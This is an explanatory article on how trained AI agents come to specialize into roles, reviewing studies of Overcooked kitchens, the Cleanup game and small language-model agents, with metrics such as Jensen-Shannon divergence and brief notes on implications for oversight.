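# How trained AI agents come to divide work into roles, and what that means for safety

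## What it means for AI agents to specialize, and how it is measured

Role specialization is the process by which AI agents in the same environment come to do different jobs. The agents may be small neural networks in a video game, robots in a warehouse, or copies of a language model that write software together. Often they start out identical and nobody tells them who should do what. After enough training or interaction, one gathers while another builds, or one hands out work and another checks it. Most research on specialization belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, though it borrows from economics, which has long studied the division of labour, and from the biology of ants and bees. Specialization matters for AI safety because roles affect which abilities and powers each agent has, and the designer may not have chosen the roles.

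### Agents, policies and rewards

In a kitchen where two cooks have to make soup, each cook is an agent, something that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and the kitchen is its environment. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. A reward is a number the agent receives after an action, such as one point for each soup that reaches the counter. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, Murphy (2024) describes the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Reinforcement learning looks for that policy by trial and error. The cook acts and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

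Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains both cooks at once, and this changes the problem, because from cook A's side cook B is part of the kitchen. If $T$ gives the probability that the kitchen moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after both cooks act, and $\pi_B$ is B's policy, then A faces

$$T_A(s' \mid s, a_A) = \sum_{a_B} T(s' \mid s, a_A, a_B)\,\pi_B(a_B \mid s).$$

When training changes $\pi_B$, the conditions A faces also change, even though the kitchen's layout stays the same. For example, fetching a bowl early is a good habit for A only while B keeps the pot full.

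When each cook earns points for its own soups, it may do well by taking the other's ingredients. A shared reward removes that conflict by giving both cooks the point whichever of them served the soup. But it also makes credit harder to assign, because a cook that stood idle while its partner served gets the same point, so training can reinforce the idling as well.

A designer also has to decide how many networks to train. Under parameter sharing, every agent uses the same network weights, so agents that receive the same input get the same output. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a shared network can still give each agent its own policy if the input also identifies the agent. For example, the observation "pot full" becomes "pot full, cook A" or "pot full, cook B". The two cooks then never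 receive the same input, and the network can return the best action for each. A single labelled policy can therefore represent any pair of separate policies.

The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that a network of a given size will learn it. In *ROMA*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) think a single shared policy has a lot to learn when the work has many parts, and they give Adam Smith's pin factory, with its eighteen tasks, as an example. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) takes a middle course by sorting the agents into groups before reinforcement learning begins and giving each group its own network.

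### Three things called a role

A role is a stable pattern of activity that one agent shows and others do not. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses a kitchen as its test bed and distinguishes generalist teams, in which both cooks do every part of the job, from specialist teams, in which one cook might fill the pot while the other fetches bowls and serves. But researchers use the word "role" for patterns with quite different origins.

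A designer can assign roles, for example by telling cook A in the kitchen "you are the chef" before work starts. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports that language-model agents developed distinct and stable identities when they were given personas and prompted to reason about the other agents.

A role can also arise within a single task. For example, if no one has been named chef, A may happen to reach the stove first, B adjusts, and they keep that arrangement for the rest of the shift. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) describes language-model agents with equal skills that settled into a division of labour without central coordination. The study's score for how firmly the division was fixed levelled off at 0.972 for these agents and at 0.985 for agents that began with complementary skills.

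Agents can also learn a role over training. After thousands of shifts, cook A goes to the stove as soon as a shift starts because training has changed its policy. A recent example is *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system in which a language model hires copies of itself. In its software tasks, the share of copies hired to build fell by 25.8 percentage points over training, while the shares hired to lead and to verify rose.

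Roles can come from both training and the current situation. In *ROMA*, agents trained on a combat game learn how to divide the work into roles, but each agent's role depends on what it observes at the moment and can change within one battle.

### Differences in weights and differences in context

How a role arose is separate from where the difference between the agents is stored. In weight-level specialization, the agents have different trained networks. In context-level specialization, they run the same network and differ only in their instructions, history and tools. For example, two cooking agents could have separately trained networks, or they could share one network and be given different recipes. The roles in *Avalon-M1* are learned, and they are also context-level because every copy runs the same policy.

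Suppose the cook at the stove starts doing something dangerous with it. If the cooks have separate networks and only this one has learned to use the stove, switching it off removes the skill, and its partner cannot make soup without more training. If both run the same network, the skill remains after one is switched off. Another copy can take over as soon as it receives the same instructions and tools, and perhaps the notes its predecessor kept. This helps when a machine breaks down, but it is a problem when the aim is to remove a dangerous ability.

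Retraining runs into a similar difference. A developer can retrain a stove cook that has its own network and leave the other network alone, although the other cook has adapted to its partner's old habits and may now wait for a pot that comes late. With a shared network there is no separate stove cook to retrain. An update to the weights can affect every role, so a correction may spread to the whole group, and so may a mistake. The narrower remedy is to change that cook's instructions or take away its access to the stove, which needs no training at all. (These are consequences of the definitions, not experimental results. Real systems can combine both kinds of specialization.)

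### How identical agents come apart

Suppose both cooks start with the same policy and divide their time evenly between cooking and serving. Their actions are partly random, because learning by trial and error requires it. Over the first few shifts, A happens to be at the stove slightly more often when a soup succeeds, so training makes A slightly more likely to go there again. B now finds the stove occupied more often, so its trips there bring less reward and its trips to the counter bring more. B therefore drifts towards serving, which increases the reward A gets from cooking. This feedback widens the initial chance difference, and B would have become the cook if it had happened to be at the stove for more of the early successes.

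*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) gives some evidence that tiny differences between agents can have large effects on how they behave together. The agents moved across grids towards a single goal. They all ran the same network, and only an identity label told them apart. With labels, training settled into distinct regimes: coordinated in small and uncrowded grids, jammed in large or crowded ones, and unstable in between. Without labels, the regimes vanished, and the fluctuations in training error stayed low and flat. Yamaguchi concludes that small asymmetries accumulate through interaction. The experiment measured coordination and stability, not roles, so it is better evidence that small differences grow than that they lead to specialized roles.

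Li (2026) tracks this amplification in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*. Identical learners make predictions under changing conditions, such as clear, cloudy or stormy weather, and start with no preference among them. In each round, only the most accurate learner gets an update. It improves its estimate of which forecasting method works in that condition, so it is better informed than its rivals the next time the condition occurs. Its recorded preference for the condition also rises by $\eta(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the current preference and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With four conditions and a learning rate of 0.1, one win raises a preference from 0.25 to about 0.30 after the four preferences are rescaled to sum to one.

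Across six kinds of real data, the learners averaged 0.75 on an index that runs from 0 (equal preferences) to 1 (a single condition). An optional bonus for working in a preferred condition sped up specialization, but the index still exceeded 0.30 without it, against about 0.13 for a random baseline. These learners competed in a winner-take-all contest rather than sharing a team reward. On the same data, Li found that standard multi-agent training methods left learners much alike, with indices below 0.20. Chance and repetition alone are therefore not enough, and agents must also do worse when they copy their neighbours. The contest has this effect in Li's system, and a single stove can have it in the kitchen, which is why Mieczkowski and colleagues try to predict specialization from the layout of the task.

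Increasing returns supply another such pressure. An agent has increasing returns when concentrating on one job makes it better at that job, as practice does for people. Di, Chen and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Specialization from Global Optimizing Evolution in a Multi-Agent System*, put 30 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 squares with eight patches of resources. A single number $q$ between 0 and 1 described each agent. With probability $q$ the agent moved at random, which might uncover a new patch; otherwise it went to the best place that anyone in the colony knew of. The increasing returns came in through two formulas:

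$$b = b_0(1-q), \qquad \beta = \beta_0(1-q).$$

Here $b$ is the rate at which the agent harvests and $\beta$ is its movement penalty per unit of distance. A pure exploiter ($q=0$) harvests at the full rate and incurs the full movement penalty, while a pure searcher ($q=1$) harvests nothing and moves without penalty.

All 30 agents started at $q=0.52$. In each generation, every agent had a one in ten chance of its $q$ randomly moving up or down by 0.05. If the colony's average return rose, the changed agent moved another 0.05 in the same direction, and a copy of it replaced a poor performer. If the return fell, the changed agent could be replaced by a good performer. Over many generations the colony split into exploiters near 0 and searchers near 1, and its return rose. Starting all agents at 0.82, or at random values, led to nearly the same split. With four patches instead of eight, more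 agents became searchers. The evolved colonies came close to the best fully specialized ones, with average returns of 35.39 against 37.01 for eight patches and 10.48 against 12.01 for four.

A simplified version of the model with two agents shows where the gain from specialization comes from. Suppose each search costs an agent $C(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of its time it spends searching. Two agents that each split their time evenly between searching and exploiting have a total expected search cost of $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5\,C = 0.5\,C$. A pure searcher and a pure exploiter do the same amount of searching and have the same total harvesting capacity, but their search cost is zero because the searcher's cost per search is zero and the exploiter never searches. Di and colleagues treat the chance of finding a resource as equal in the two teams, so the specialized pair does better by $0.5\,C$.

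That advantage is built into the payoff. No agent in the simulation improves with practice, and evolution on the colony's total return takes the place of reinforcement learning. The simulation shows that random variation and a collective score will find a division of labour when one raises that score. Some colonies later lost their searchers, however. When a searcher's $q$ happened to drop, it hurt the colony and was replaced by a copy of an exploiter. Colonies left with only exploiters had great difficulty recovering the division of labour.

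*Division of Labor as the Result of Phase Transition* by Wu, Di and Yang (2003), which presents a slightly earlier model from the same circle, does include literal practice. Identical agents split their time between two tasks, and their productivity at each depends on the hours they have already spent on it. When skill could grow without limit, the agents always specialized. When skill levelled off, they specialized only if the possible gain from practice passed a threshold, and gains from trading with one another lowered that threshold. The agents did not divide the work when practice brought no gain.

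### Putting a number on it

Mieczkowski and colleagues measure specialization with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how agents distribute their actions. Count what each cook did over a shift and turn the counts into shares, $P_A$ and $P_B$. Average the two to get the team's mixture, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_A + P_B)$. The divergence is each cook's average distance from that mixture:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P_A, P_B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P_A(a)\log_2\frac{P_A(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P_B(a)\log_2\frac{P_B(a)}{M(a)}.$$

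Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, and an action that a cook never takes contributes zero to that cook's sum.

Take two tasks, cooking and serving. If both cooks spend half their actions on each, then $P_A$, $P_B$ and $M$ are all the same, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the score is 0. If A only cooks and B only serves, the mixture is half and half, each cook's sum is $1 \times \log_2(1/0.5) = 1$, and the score is 1. If A divides its actions 75/25 and B 25/75, the mixture is again half and half, and each cook's sum is

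$$0.75\log_2(1.5) + 0.25\log_2(0.5) \approx 0.439 - 0.25 = 0.189.$$

A split that looks halfway to full specialization scores only about 0.19. With $N$ agents, each term has weight $1/N$ and the maximum rises to $\log_2 N$ bits, so four agents with four separate jobs score 2. Researchers therefore need to rescale scores before comparing teams of different sizes.

Other indices describe each agent separately. Li divides the entropy of an agent's shares (a measure of how evenly they are spread) by its maximum and subtracts the result from 1. *Individual specialization in multi-task environments with multiagent reinforcement learners* (2019) divides the difference between an agent's two task counts by their sum. It found that specialization rose with the number of agents. The last row of this comparison shows why the choice of index matters.

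| Cook A, cooking/serving | Cook B, cooking/serving | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | Li's index, average | Difference over sum, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 75/25 | 25/75 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100/0 | 100/0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two cooks who both only cook are narrow, but they have not divided anything between them. Only the Jensen-Shannon divergence registers this.

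The divergence also has limits. Because it compares shares of actions rather than totals, a cook who takes four actions and one who takes four hundred can score 0 together. Two cooks who swap jobs halfway through a shift also score 0 over the whole shift, even though they divided the work throughout. The most serious limit for safety is that the divergence measures what agents did, not what they could do. Two cooks can score 1 because each knows only half the job, or because both know the whole job and found it convenient to split it.

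Measuring what agents can do requires a different kind of test. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) runs every agent alone on every input, labels the agent with the lowest error the expert for that input, and measures how closely the choice of expert follows the input's category. Sending work evenly to all agents cannot by itself raise this score. But the score can come close to 1 when one agent is the expert for almost every input and the others cover tiny shares, so the study also reports how fully the population uses its members. System neural diversity compares the agents' policies directly. A removal test measures how far the group's performance falls without one agent, which also depends on how well the others can fill in.

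Three questions matter for safety in each of the following cases. Does the division of work concentrate risky capabilities in a few agents? Does it make the group's behaviour harder to predict, for instance because a second training run gives the same jobs to different agents? Which training choices, such as the reward, the number of agents or whether they share networks, change the roles that form?

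## Kitchen teams: when dividing the work pays

Mieczkowski and colleagues use only the structure of the task and the size of the team to predict whether two agents trained as cooks will become generalists or specialists. They tested the prediction on thousands of simulated kitchens. The agents learned their roles in training instead of being assigned them, and each had its own small network, so the specialization was in the weights.

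The kitchens come from Overcooked-AI, a simplified research version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks move around a small grid of floor tiles and counters. For a one-onion soup, someone has to pick up an onion, put it in a pot, start the cooking, fetch a bowl, fill it and carry it to the serving station. A cook can hold only one thing at a time, so a three-onion soup takes three trips to the pot before cooking can start. These steps are the subtasks, and some can't be done until others are finished.

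### From Amdahl's law to a prediction

The prediction rests on task parallelizability, the extent to which several agents can carry out parts of a task at the same time. Computer engineers face the same issue when they add processors to a machine. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. If a fraction $f$ of the work runs $s$ times as fast and the rest runs at the old speed, the whole program speeds up by

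$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

Mieczkowski and colleagues treat cooks like processors. They first work out what share of the total time each subtask takes, based on the walking distance between workstations and counting cooking as 10 time steps. Then they look for bottlenecks, which can come from equipment, such as a single pot that two cooks cannot fill at once, or from space, such as a gap in the counters that only one cook can pass through. They find the spatial bottlenecks by measuring how many of the shortest routes through the kitchen use the same stretch of floor.

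Write $f_i$ for the share of time that subtask $i$ takes, $c_i$ for the number of agents that can do it at once, and $N$ for the size of the team. The speed-up from having $N$ generalists instead of one is then

$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_i f_i / \min(N, c_i)}.$$

Suppose two cooks share one pot, the pot stage takes 0.4 of the time, and they can do the remaining 0.6 side by side. The pot stage gets no faster and the rest goes twice as fast, so $S = 1/(0.4 + 0.3) \approx 1.43$. Two generalists would make soup only 1.43 times as fast as one cook. This is below the team size of 2, which favours specialists. A second pot would raise $S$ to 2 and remove the reason to specialize. Adding cooks would strengthen it, because with four cooks and one pot, $S$ is 1.82, which is much further below the team size.

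Bramley, Lucas and colleagues, from the same group, called the formula a heuristic in a conference abstract. The first full version of the work used separate measures of equipment and space. In the latest version, the formula is a closed-form bound that depends only on the team's size and how much of the task can be done in parallel. The example gives 1.43 either way.

However, $S$ gives only the generalists' speed. If one cook handles the pot stage and the other does everything else, the cook with more work sets the pace. The pair then finishes a soup every 0.6 units of time, which makes them 1.67 times as fast as a lone cook, compared with 1.43 for the generalists. But if the pot stage took only 0.1 of the time, the generalists would reach 1.82 and the specialists only 1.11, because the cook at the pot would be idle most of the time. An $S$ below the team size therefore shows that generalists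 lose some time to queuing, but not that specialists would be faster.

Generalists can also do better than the formula predicts. The calculation assumes that both cooks follow the recipe in step, so they always need the pot at the same time. If the second cook starts when the first is halfway through a soup, one can use the pot while the other does the other steps. In the example, neither would then have to wait, and together they would work twice as fast as one cook. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that Amdahl's law leaves out this kind of overlap. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026), a follow-up with pairs of people and pairs of trained agents, reports that the agents occasionally avoided a bottleneck through precise timing that the human pairs could not manage.

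### Testing the prediction

For the first experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues generated 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans. They varied the recipe and the number and placement of onion piles, pots, bowls and serving stations. In each kitchen, they trained two agents for 10 million time steps with each of five random seeds. During the first quarter of training, each agent also earned a shrinking bonus for useful steps such as adding an onion to the pot, so the early incentives were partly individual. Of the five runs, the researchers kept the one with the highest joint reward and scored its specialization from 0 to 1 with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

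Most teams specialized. Divergence was at least 0.5 in 74.9% of all teams and above 0.9 in 48.9%, while 22.3% were almost pure generalists, with scores below 0.1. Average divergence was 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in those with two. Extra bowls or serving stations made no significant difference, presumably because cooks rarely had to queue for them. Average divergence rose with the number of spatial bottlenecks, from 0.61 in the kitchens with the fewest to 0.86 in those with the most. Recipe length had a less regular effect, with averages of 0.54 for one ingredient, 0.73 for two and 0.67 for three.

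The formula that combines these influences predicted specialization only moderately well. The more a kitchen's layout favoured generalists, the less its cooks specialized, with an average correlation of −0.49 across the floor plans. The correlation ranged from −0.70 in an L-shaped kitchen to −0.24 in one made of two islands, and in three of the 14 plans it was not statistically significant. A classifier that used the formula to sort teams into specialists and generalists was right 74.2% of the time, about as often as if it had called every team specialist. It was right 93% of the time when it predicted specialists but only 46% of the time when it predicted generalists, because many teams divided the work in kitchens where, according to the formula, they had little reason to.

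The floor plans also differed in size, and larger grids went with more specialization even after the researchers controlled for bottlenecks (a correlation of 0.38). The second experiment therefore kept every kitchen at 5 by 5 tiles. It used six arrangements of counters, one or two pots, four placements of the workstations and three recipes, with 10 training runs for each combination. Generalists made up 42% of the teams, up from 25% in the first experiment. The negative correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the classifier was 90.9% accurate, compared with 58% for always guessing "specialist".

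With size held fixed, the number of pots had a larger effect. Adding a second pot lowered average divergence from 0.68 to 0.28 and raised average reward from 14.9 to 18.9. Most arrangements of counters in the middle of the room made little difference. Five of the six averaged between 0.30 and 0.40, including the one with two dividers, and only a single long divider pushed the average up to 0.75. Mieczkowski and colleagues conclude that a designer can encourage or discourage roles by changing the environment, without changing the training algorithm. For a developer who wants interchangeable agents, the paper's most practical lesson is probably to find the resource the agents queue for and add another.

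The latest version also tests two standard benchmarks at opposite extremes of the formula. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, teams of units fight battles, and any number of units can fire at the same enemy, so every $c_i$ is at least $N$ and $S$ equals the team size. In the Multi-Particle Environment, where simple agents move around a plane, the tasks have bottlenecks that admit one agent at a time, so $S$ is 1 however large the team is. As predicted, the agents behaved mostly as generalists in StarCraft and as specialists in the particle tasks. These are easy cases, because a formula could be right at both extremes and still be poor in between, where the kitchens are. The StarCraft result also affects how to interpret the combat roles in *ROMA*. Wang and colleagues used a training method that explicitly rewards the formation of roles, so their agents' roles do not show that the battles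 required any.

### Roles that the task did not call for

Experiment 3 looks at the effect of size more closely. Mieczkowski and colleagues built seven versions of a kitchen, from small to large, without changing the best way to work in it. In one condition the added space was floor that the cooks could wander onto. In the other they could not reach it, so the kitchen was the same in every practical respect and only the description of it grew. (Each agent receives 27 numbers for every tile, which makes 675 numbers for a 5-by-5 grid, and unreachable tiles count too.) They ran ten training runs for each size, recipe and condition. These are the averages for the smallest and largest kitchens:

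| Recipe | Added space | Divergence, smallest to largest | Reward, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One onion | Reachable | 0.75 to 1.00 | 24.8 to 24.3 |
| One onion | Unreachable | 0.75 to 0.58 | 24.8 to 26.3 |
| Three onions | Reachable | 0.31 to 0.75 | 13.7 to 6.7 |
| Three onions | Unreachable | 0.31 to 0.71 | 13.7 to 6.5 |

The third row has the clearest result. As the reachable floor grew, cooks making three-onion soup specialized more and earned about half as much, although the best policy for this recipe was still to generalize. In a related comparison of four floor plans of the same size, at least 87.5% of the three-onion runs on each plan ended with a divergence near 0.6, although the optimal strategy had a divergence of 0.

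Training can lead cooks to specialize even when dividing the work doesn't help. A generalist has to learn every step from the first onion to the serving station, and in a large kitchen it rarely completes them all by trial and error. A specialist has fewer routes and workstations to learn. Once one cook can fill a pot, the other gets rewarded for learning to serve, and each then depends on the other. If the serving cook starts experimenting with onions, soups go undelivered and the reward drops, so training returns it to serving. Mieczkowski and colleagues call this a locally optimal strategy, meaning that small changes make it worse even though a very different strategy would be better.

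The evidence for this explanation has some gaps. The paper's main text says that specialization also rose when the reachable floor stayed the same, but the detailed results do not show a steady rise. With three onions and unreachable space, divergence jumped from 0.31 in the smallest kitchen to 0.99 in the next size up, then moved between 0.48 and 0.89. Its overall correlation with size was −0.04. Some runs learned nothing useful and have no divergence score, so the average for the largest of these kitchens comes from only five of the ten runs. The fall in reward also may not be due to the roles. Agents in a large kitchen could be learning everything badly, with specialization as one symptom. The one-onion results suggest this, since those cooks specialized completely in the largest kitchen and lost almost no reward.

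The comparison with people makes the case somewhat stronger. *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* reports that human pairs closely matched the predicted effects of bottlenecks across its experiments, and that trained agents mostly reached similar solutions on their own. It attributes some of the remaining differences between people and agents to biases in the training algorithms. If people do what a task's structure predicts and agents facing the same task do something else, it is natural to suspect the agents' training.

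The reason for the split matters for safety. Cooks who divide the work because there is only one pot may both know the whole recipe, while cooks who divide it because the recipe was too hard to learn probably do not. Divergence is the same in both cases, but a removal test would help distinguish them and would be worth running on any team trained in a large environment. These networks had only two layers of 64 units, and larger ones might find the generalist solution more easily, but developers also train current systems in environments vastly larger than a kitchen.

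In the third experiment, specialization varied widely between the ten runs in the smallest three-onion kitchen, even though only the random seed differed. Divergence averaged 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.48. On a scale from 0 to 1, seven generalist teams and three fully specialized ones would produce about the same figures. The first two experiments don't show such variation because they keep only the best run for each kitchen, although Mieczkowski and colleagues report that the overall distribution of strategies was similar across seeds. The formula may therefore describe a large collection of kitchens well but predict any one training run poorly. It also doesn't predict which cook will take which job, or whether cooks from separate runs could work together.

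### How the shape of the reward matters

Bottlenecks are a property of the environment, but designers also choose the reward. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out which team rewards give agents that behave differently an advantage over agents that all behave alike. Each of $N$ agents divides a fixed amount of effort among $M$ tasks. An inner operator turns everyone's effort on one task into a score for that task, and an outer operator combines the scores into a single shared reward:

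$$R = \text{outer}(T_1, \dots, T_M), \qquad T_j = \text{inner}(e_{1j}, \dots, e_{Nj}),$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the effort that agent $i$ puts into task $j$. There is no space or time in this basic setting, so nobody walks anywhere or waits for a pot.

They proved that the answer depends on the curvature of the two operators. Differences help when the inner operator gives a task a higher score if a few agents supply the effort than if everyone supplies a little, and the outer operator gives the team a low score if it neglects a task. Mathematically, the inner operator has to be convex in a suitable sense and the outer one concave.

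Suppose two cooks each have an hour to divide between soup and bread, and the reward is the lower of the two dishes' scores because a meal needs both. If a dish's score is the sum of the squares of the hours each cook spends on it, an hour from one cook is worth more than half an hour from each. When both cooks split their time evenly, each dish scores $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, so the reward is 0.5. When one makes soup and the other bread, each dish scores 1, so the reward is 1. If the score uses square roots instead of squares, each cook's first minutes on a dish count the most. Splitting time evenly then earns $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$, while specializing still earns 1.

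The outer operator matters just as much. If the reward in the squares example is instead the higher of the two scores, both cooks should make soup, which earns 2, while a team of specialists earns only 1. Each dish's score still rewards concentrated effort, but the team no longer needs the second dish, so identical agents do best.

If the inner operator is concave, a team gains nothing from differences between its agents. When every agent in a mixed team switches to the team's average division of effort, the total effort on each task stays the same but is now spread evenly across the agents. A concave inner operator favours even effort, so the team of identical agents scores at least as high as the mixed one.

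The one-pot kitchen fits into this scheme as well. If only one cook can use the pot at a time, the second cook's effort there is wasted, and a rough score for the pot stage is the larger of the two efforts. The maximum is a convex function, so a physical bottleneck can create the same pressure towards specialists as a reward that favours concentrated effort. (This is a simplification, since it ignores the chance to take turns.)

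Amir, Bettini and Prorok also tested the theory on agents that move around and learn by reinforcement. Their algorithm adjusts an environment's settings to maximize the advantage of having agents that differ, and it arrived at the kinds of reward the theory predicts. So a designer can change the shape of the reward, like the number of pots, to get more or less specialization. But the theorem compares the best that each kind of team can achieve, and training does not always find the best. The cooks in the large three-onion kitchens specialized even though a generalist policy would have earned more reward. A reward that gives specialists no advantage may therefore not be enough to keep agents alike.

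## The Cleanup game: agents that work and agents that live off the work

In the kitchens, both cooks received the same reward for every soup, so neither lost anything by taking one job rather than the other. In the Cleanup game, each agent instead earns its own reward, one point for every apple it eats. Apples grow in an orchard only if someone keeps clearing the waste that builds up in a separate river. An agent that clears waste earns nothing for the work and misses apples while it is away from the orchard.

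*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to study whether learning agents can cooperate as people do. Five agents move around a grid and see only the area near them. At the start of each episode, the river is slightly too dirty for apples to grow, so the agents get nothing if they all go straight to the orchard. Agents can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

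### Why each agent does better when another one cleans

Suppose there are two agents, A and B. An agent that cleans spends most of its time at the river and visits the orchard in between. With some invented numbers, their harvests might look like this (A's apples first):

| | B cleans | B only picks |
|---|---|---|
| A cleans | 30, 30 | 10, 50 |
| A only picks | 50, 10 | 0, 0 |

If B cleans, A gets 30 apples by helping and 50 by staying in the orchard. If B doesn't clean, A gets 10 by cleaning and nothing otherwise. A therefore does best by doing the opposite of B, and the same holds for B. That leaves two stable arrangements, one where only A cleans and one where only B does, and each agent is better off when the other cleans. Economists call it free riding when someone enjoys a shared good without contributing to it. In this example the group harvests 60 apples whether one agent cleans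 or both do, so free riding changes only who gets them.

The problem is worse in larger groups. With four others in the orchard, a cleaner may find no apples left when it visits. It then earns zero whether it cleans or idles, so it has no incentive to keep cleaning. Hughes and colleagues checked that the real game is a dilemma of this kind. They trained some agents that could not clean and others that received a small group reward to encourage cleaning, then compared their earnings as the number of cleaners changed. As long as some others cleaned, an agent earned more by staying in the orchard.

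To fix this, they penalized agents for being ahead, a crude model of guilt. In the example, a penalty of $\beta$ for each apple of lead reduces the free rider's 50 to $50 - 40\beta$. Once $\beta$ is above 0.5, that is less than the 30 it would get by helping. Groups of five agents trained with such a penalty harvested many more apples than groups of ordinary learners. The penalty got the river cleaned, but two of the five agents did most of the cleaning.

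### Sharing apples within teams

In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided six agents into teams of equal size and gave each agent its team's average reward, so a cleaner earned as much as a teammate who picked apples. The agents learned their roles in training, with eight runs for each team arrangement.

| Arrangement | Typical split | Total harvest | Equality of rewards |
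|---|---|---|---|
| One team of six | 2 pickers, 4 cleaners | High | Complete, by definition |
| Two teams of three | 4 pickers, 2 cleaners | Highest | High |
| Three teams of two | 4 pickers, 2 cleaners | Highest, about equal to teams of three | High, but lower than for teams of three |
| Six individuals | 5 pickers, 1 cleaner | Low | Lowest |

Without teams, five agents lived off a single cleaner, which could not keep the river clean enough for many apples to grow. When all six shared rewards, they had no reason to free ride, but too many of them cleaned. In two of the eight runs, three cleaned and three picked apples, which was still not the best split. The credit problem with shared rewards may explain this. Once the river is clean, a fourth cleaner adds little, but its reward still rises with every apple anyone eats. Its reward therefore gives only a weak training signal that it should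 be picking. Radke and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Smaller teams brought back some free riding, this time by a whole team. With three teams of two, there were four pickers and two cleaners. One team only picked, while the other two each supplied a cleaner. No particular agent was predisposed to clean, since the same numbered agent took different roles in different runs.

### Seven language models at one river

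Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained seven small language models to play Cleanup together in episodes of 150 steps. The agents shared a frozen base model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that training could change. Any specialization was therefore in the adapters.

The models could not play the game one move at a time. In a test of the base model, an agent facing west fired its cleaning beam into the sand while the only dirt in view lay to the north. The model chose the beam on 95.8% of its turns, and training on single moves raised that to 98.4% but produced no apples. Mao and Perrault therefore gave the agents a menu of larger actions, such as "eat apple" or "clean dirt" at a particular place. Ordinary code removed the actions that were currently impossible, the model picked one of the rest by letter, and a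 path planner carried out the moves.

Training used a shared reward. In each round the agents played four episodes, and the algorithm compared the team's total harvest in each episode, $R_k$, with the average of the four, $\mu$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$:

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

If the four harvests are 80, 90, 100 and 130 apples, the last episode scores about 1.6, and training makes all seven agents' choices in that episode more likely. An agent that only cleaned gets the same credit as one that ate thirty apples. This removes the original game's incentive to free ride, so a split between cleaners and eaters must have some other cause.

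The agents split into roles anyway, though no prompt named any. Three became eaters and ate about 57 to 60 apples each, while three became cleaners and ate none. The seventh hardly moved. Mao and Perrault call it a helper, though it is unclear what it helped with. Maps of where the agents went show the eaters in the orchard and the cleaners along the river.

Three eaters with at least 57 apples each would have at least 171 in total, but the team's reported average is about 93 per episode, and the paper does not explain the difference. Mao and Perrault also checked the roles in only one training run, though they measured the harvest over five. Over those five runs, the main model averaged 93 apples with a standard deviation of 13, and three other small models averaged between 60 and 106, with standard deviations of about 40 to 50.

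### Why the split vanished without the menu

In another version, each agent kept its own adapter and the same kinds of actions, but wrote out its action and coordinates instead of choosing from a menu. All seven agents ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. The average harvest was 60 apples, with a standard deviation of 48.

Mao and Perrault's explanation is that the menu concentrates what each agent learns. If an agent with a menu cleans at five different places during a good episode, it has chosen an option that begins with "clean" five times, so training can strengthen one habit. With free-form output, the agent has written five different pairs of coordinates, and the credit is spread over all of them. The agents also often wrote actions that were illegal or had no effect, which made it harder to learn a steady job.

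The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed two things at once, because the free-form version removed both the short list of choices and the filter that hid impossible actions. A test that kept the filter but let agents write coordinates would separate the effects of these two changes. The comparison also rests on one training run per version.

Separate adapters mattered as well. When all seven agents trained a single adapter, the average harvest was 0.1 apples. The harvest occasionally rose to about 55 and then fell back, because the agents all cleaned or all ate. The prompts that Mao and Perrault print include the agent's number, so one network could have represented both roles, according to Terry and colleagues' proof. Training apparently did not find such a policy.

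### The same recipe in two other games

Mao and Perrault used the same method in Overcooked, in a kitchen where each cook could reach everything needed to make soup alone. The pair delivered six or seven soups per episode, but about 69% of one cook's choices were to load onions, while 72% of the other's were to wait. They never passed anything to each other. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, and take this as evidence that a high team reward does not show cooperation.

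They also ran each cook alone, which is a form of removal test. One delivered four soups and the other two, so both could make soup from start to finish. But neither delivered as many as the pair, so "idler" is a little too strong a word for the cook that waited. Either it did something useful in the rest of its turns, or its partner played worse in an empty kitchen, where it had never trained. In a second kitchen, where making soup required passing ingredients across a counter, the pair delivered 7.6 soups and each cook alone delivered none.

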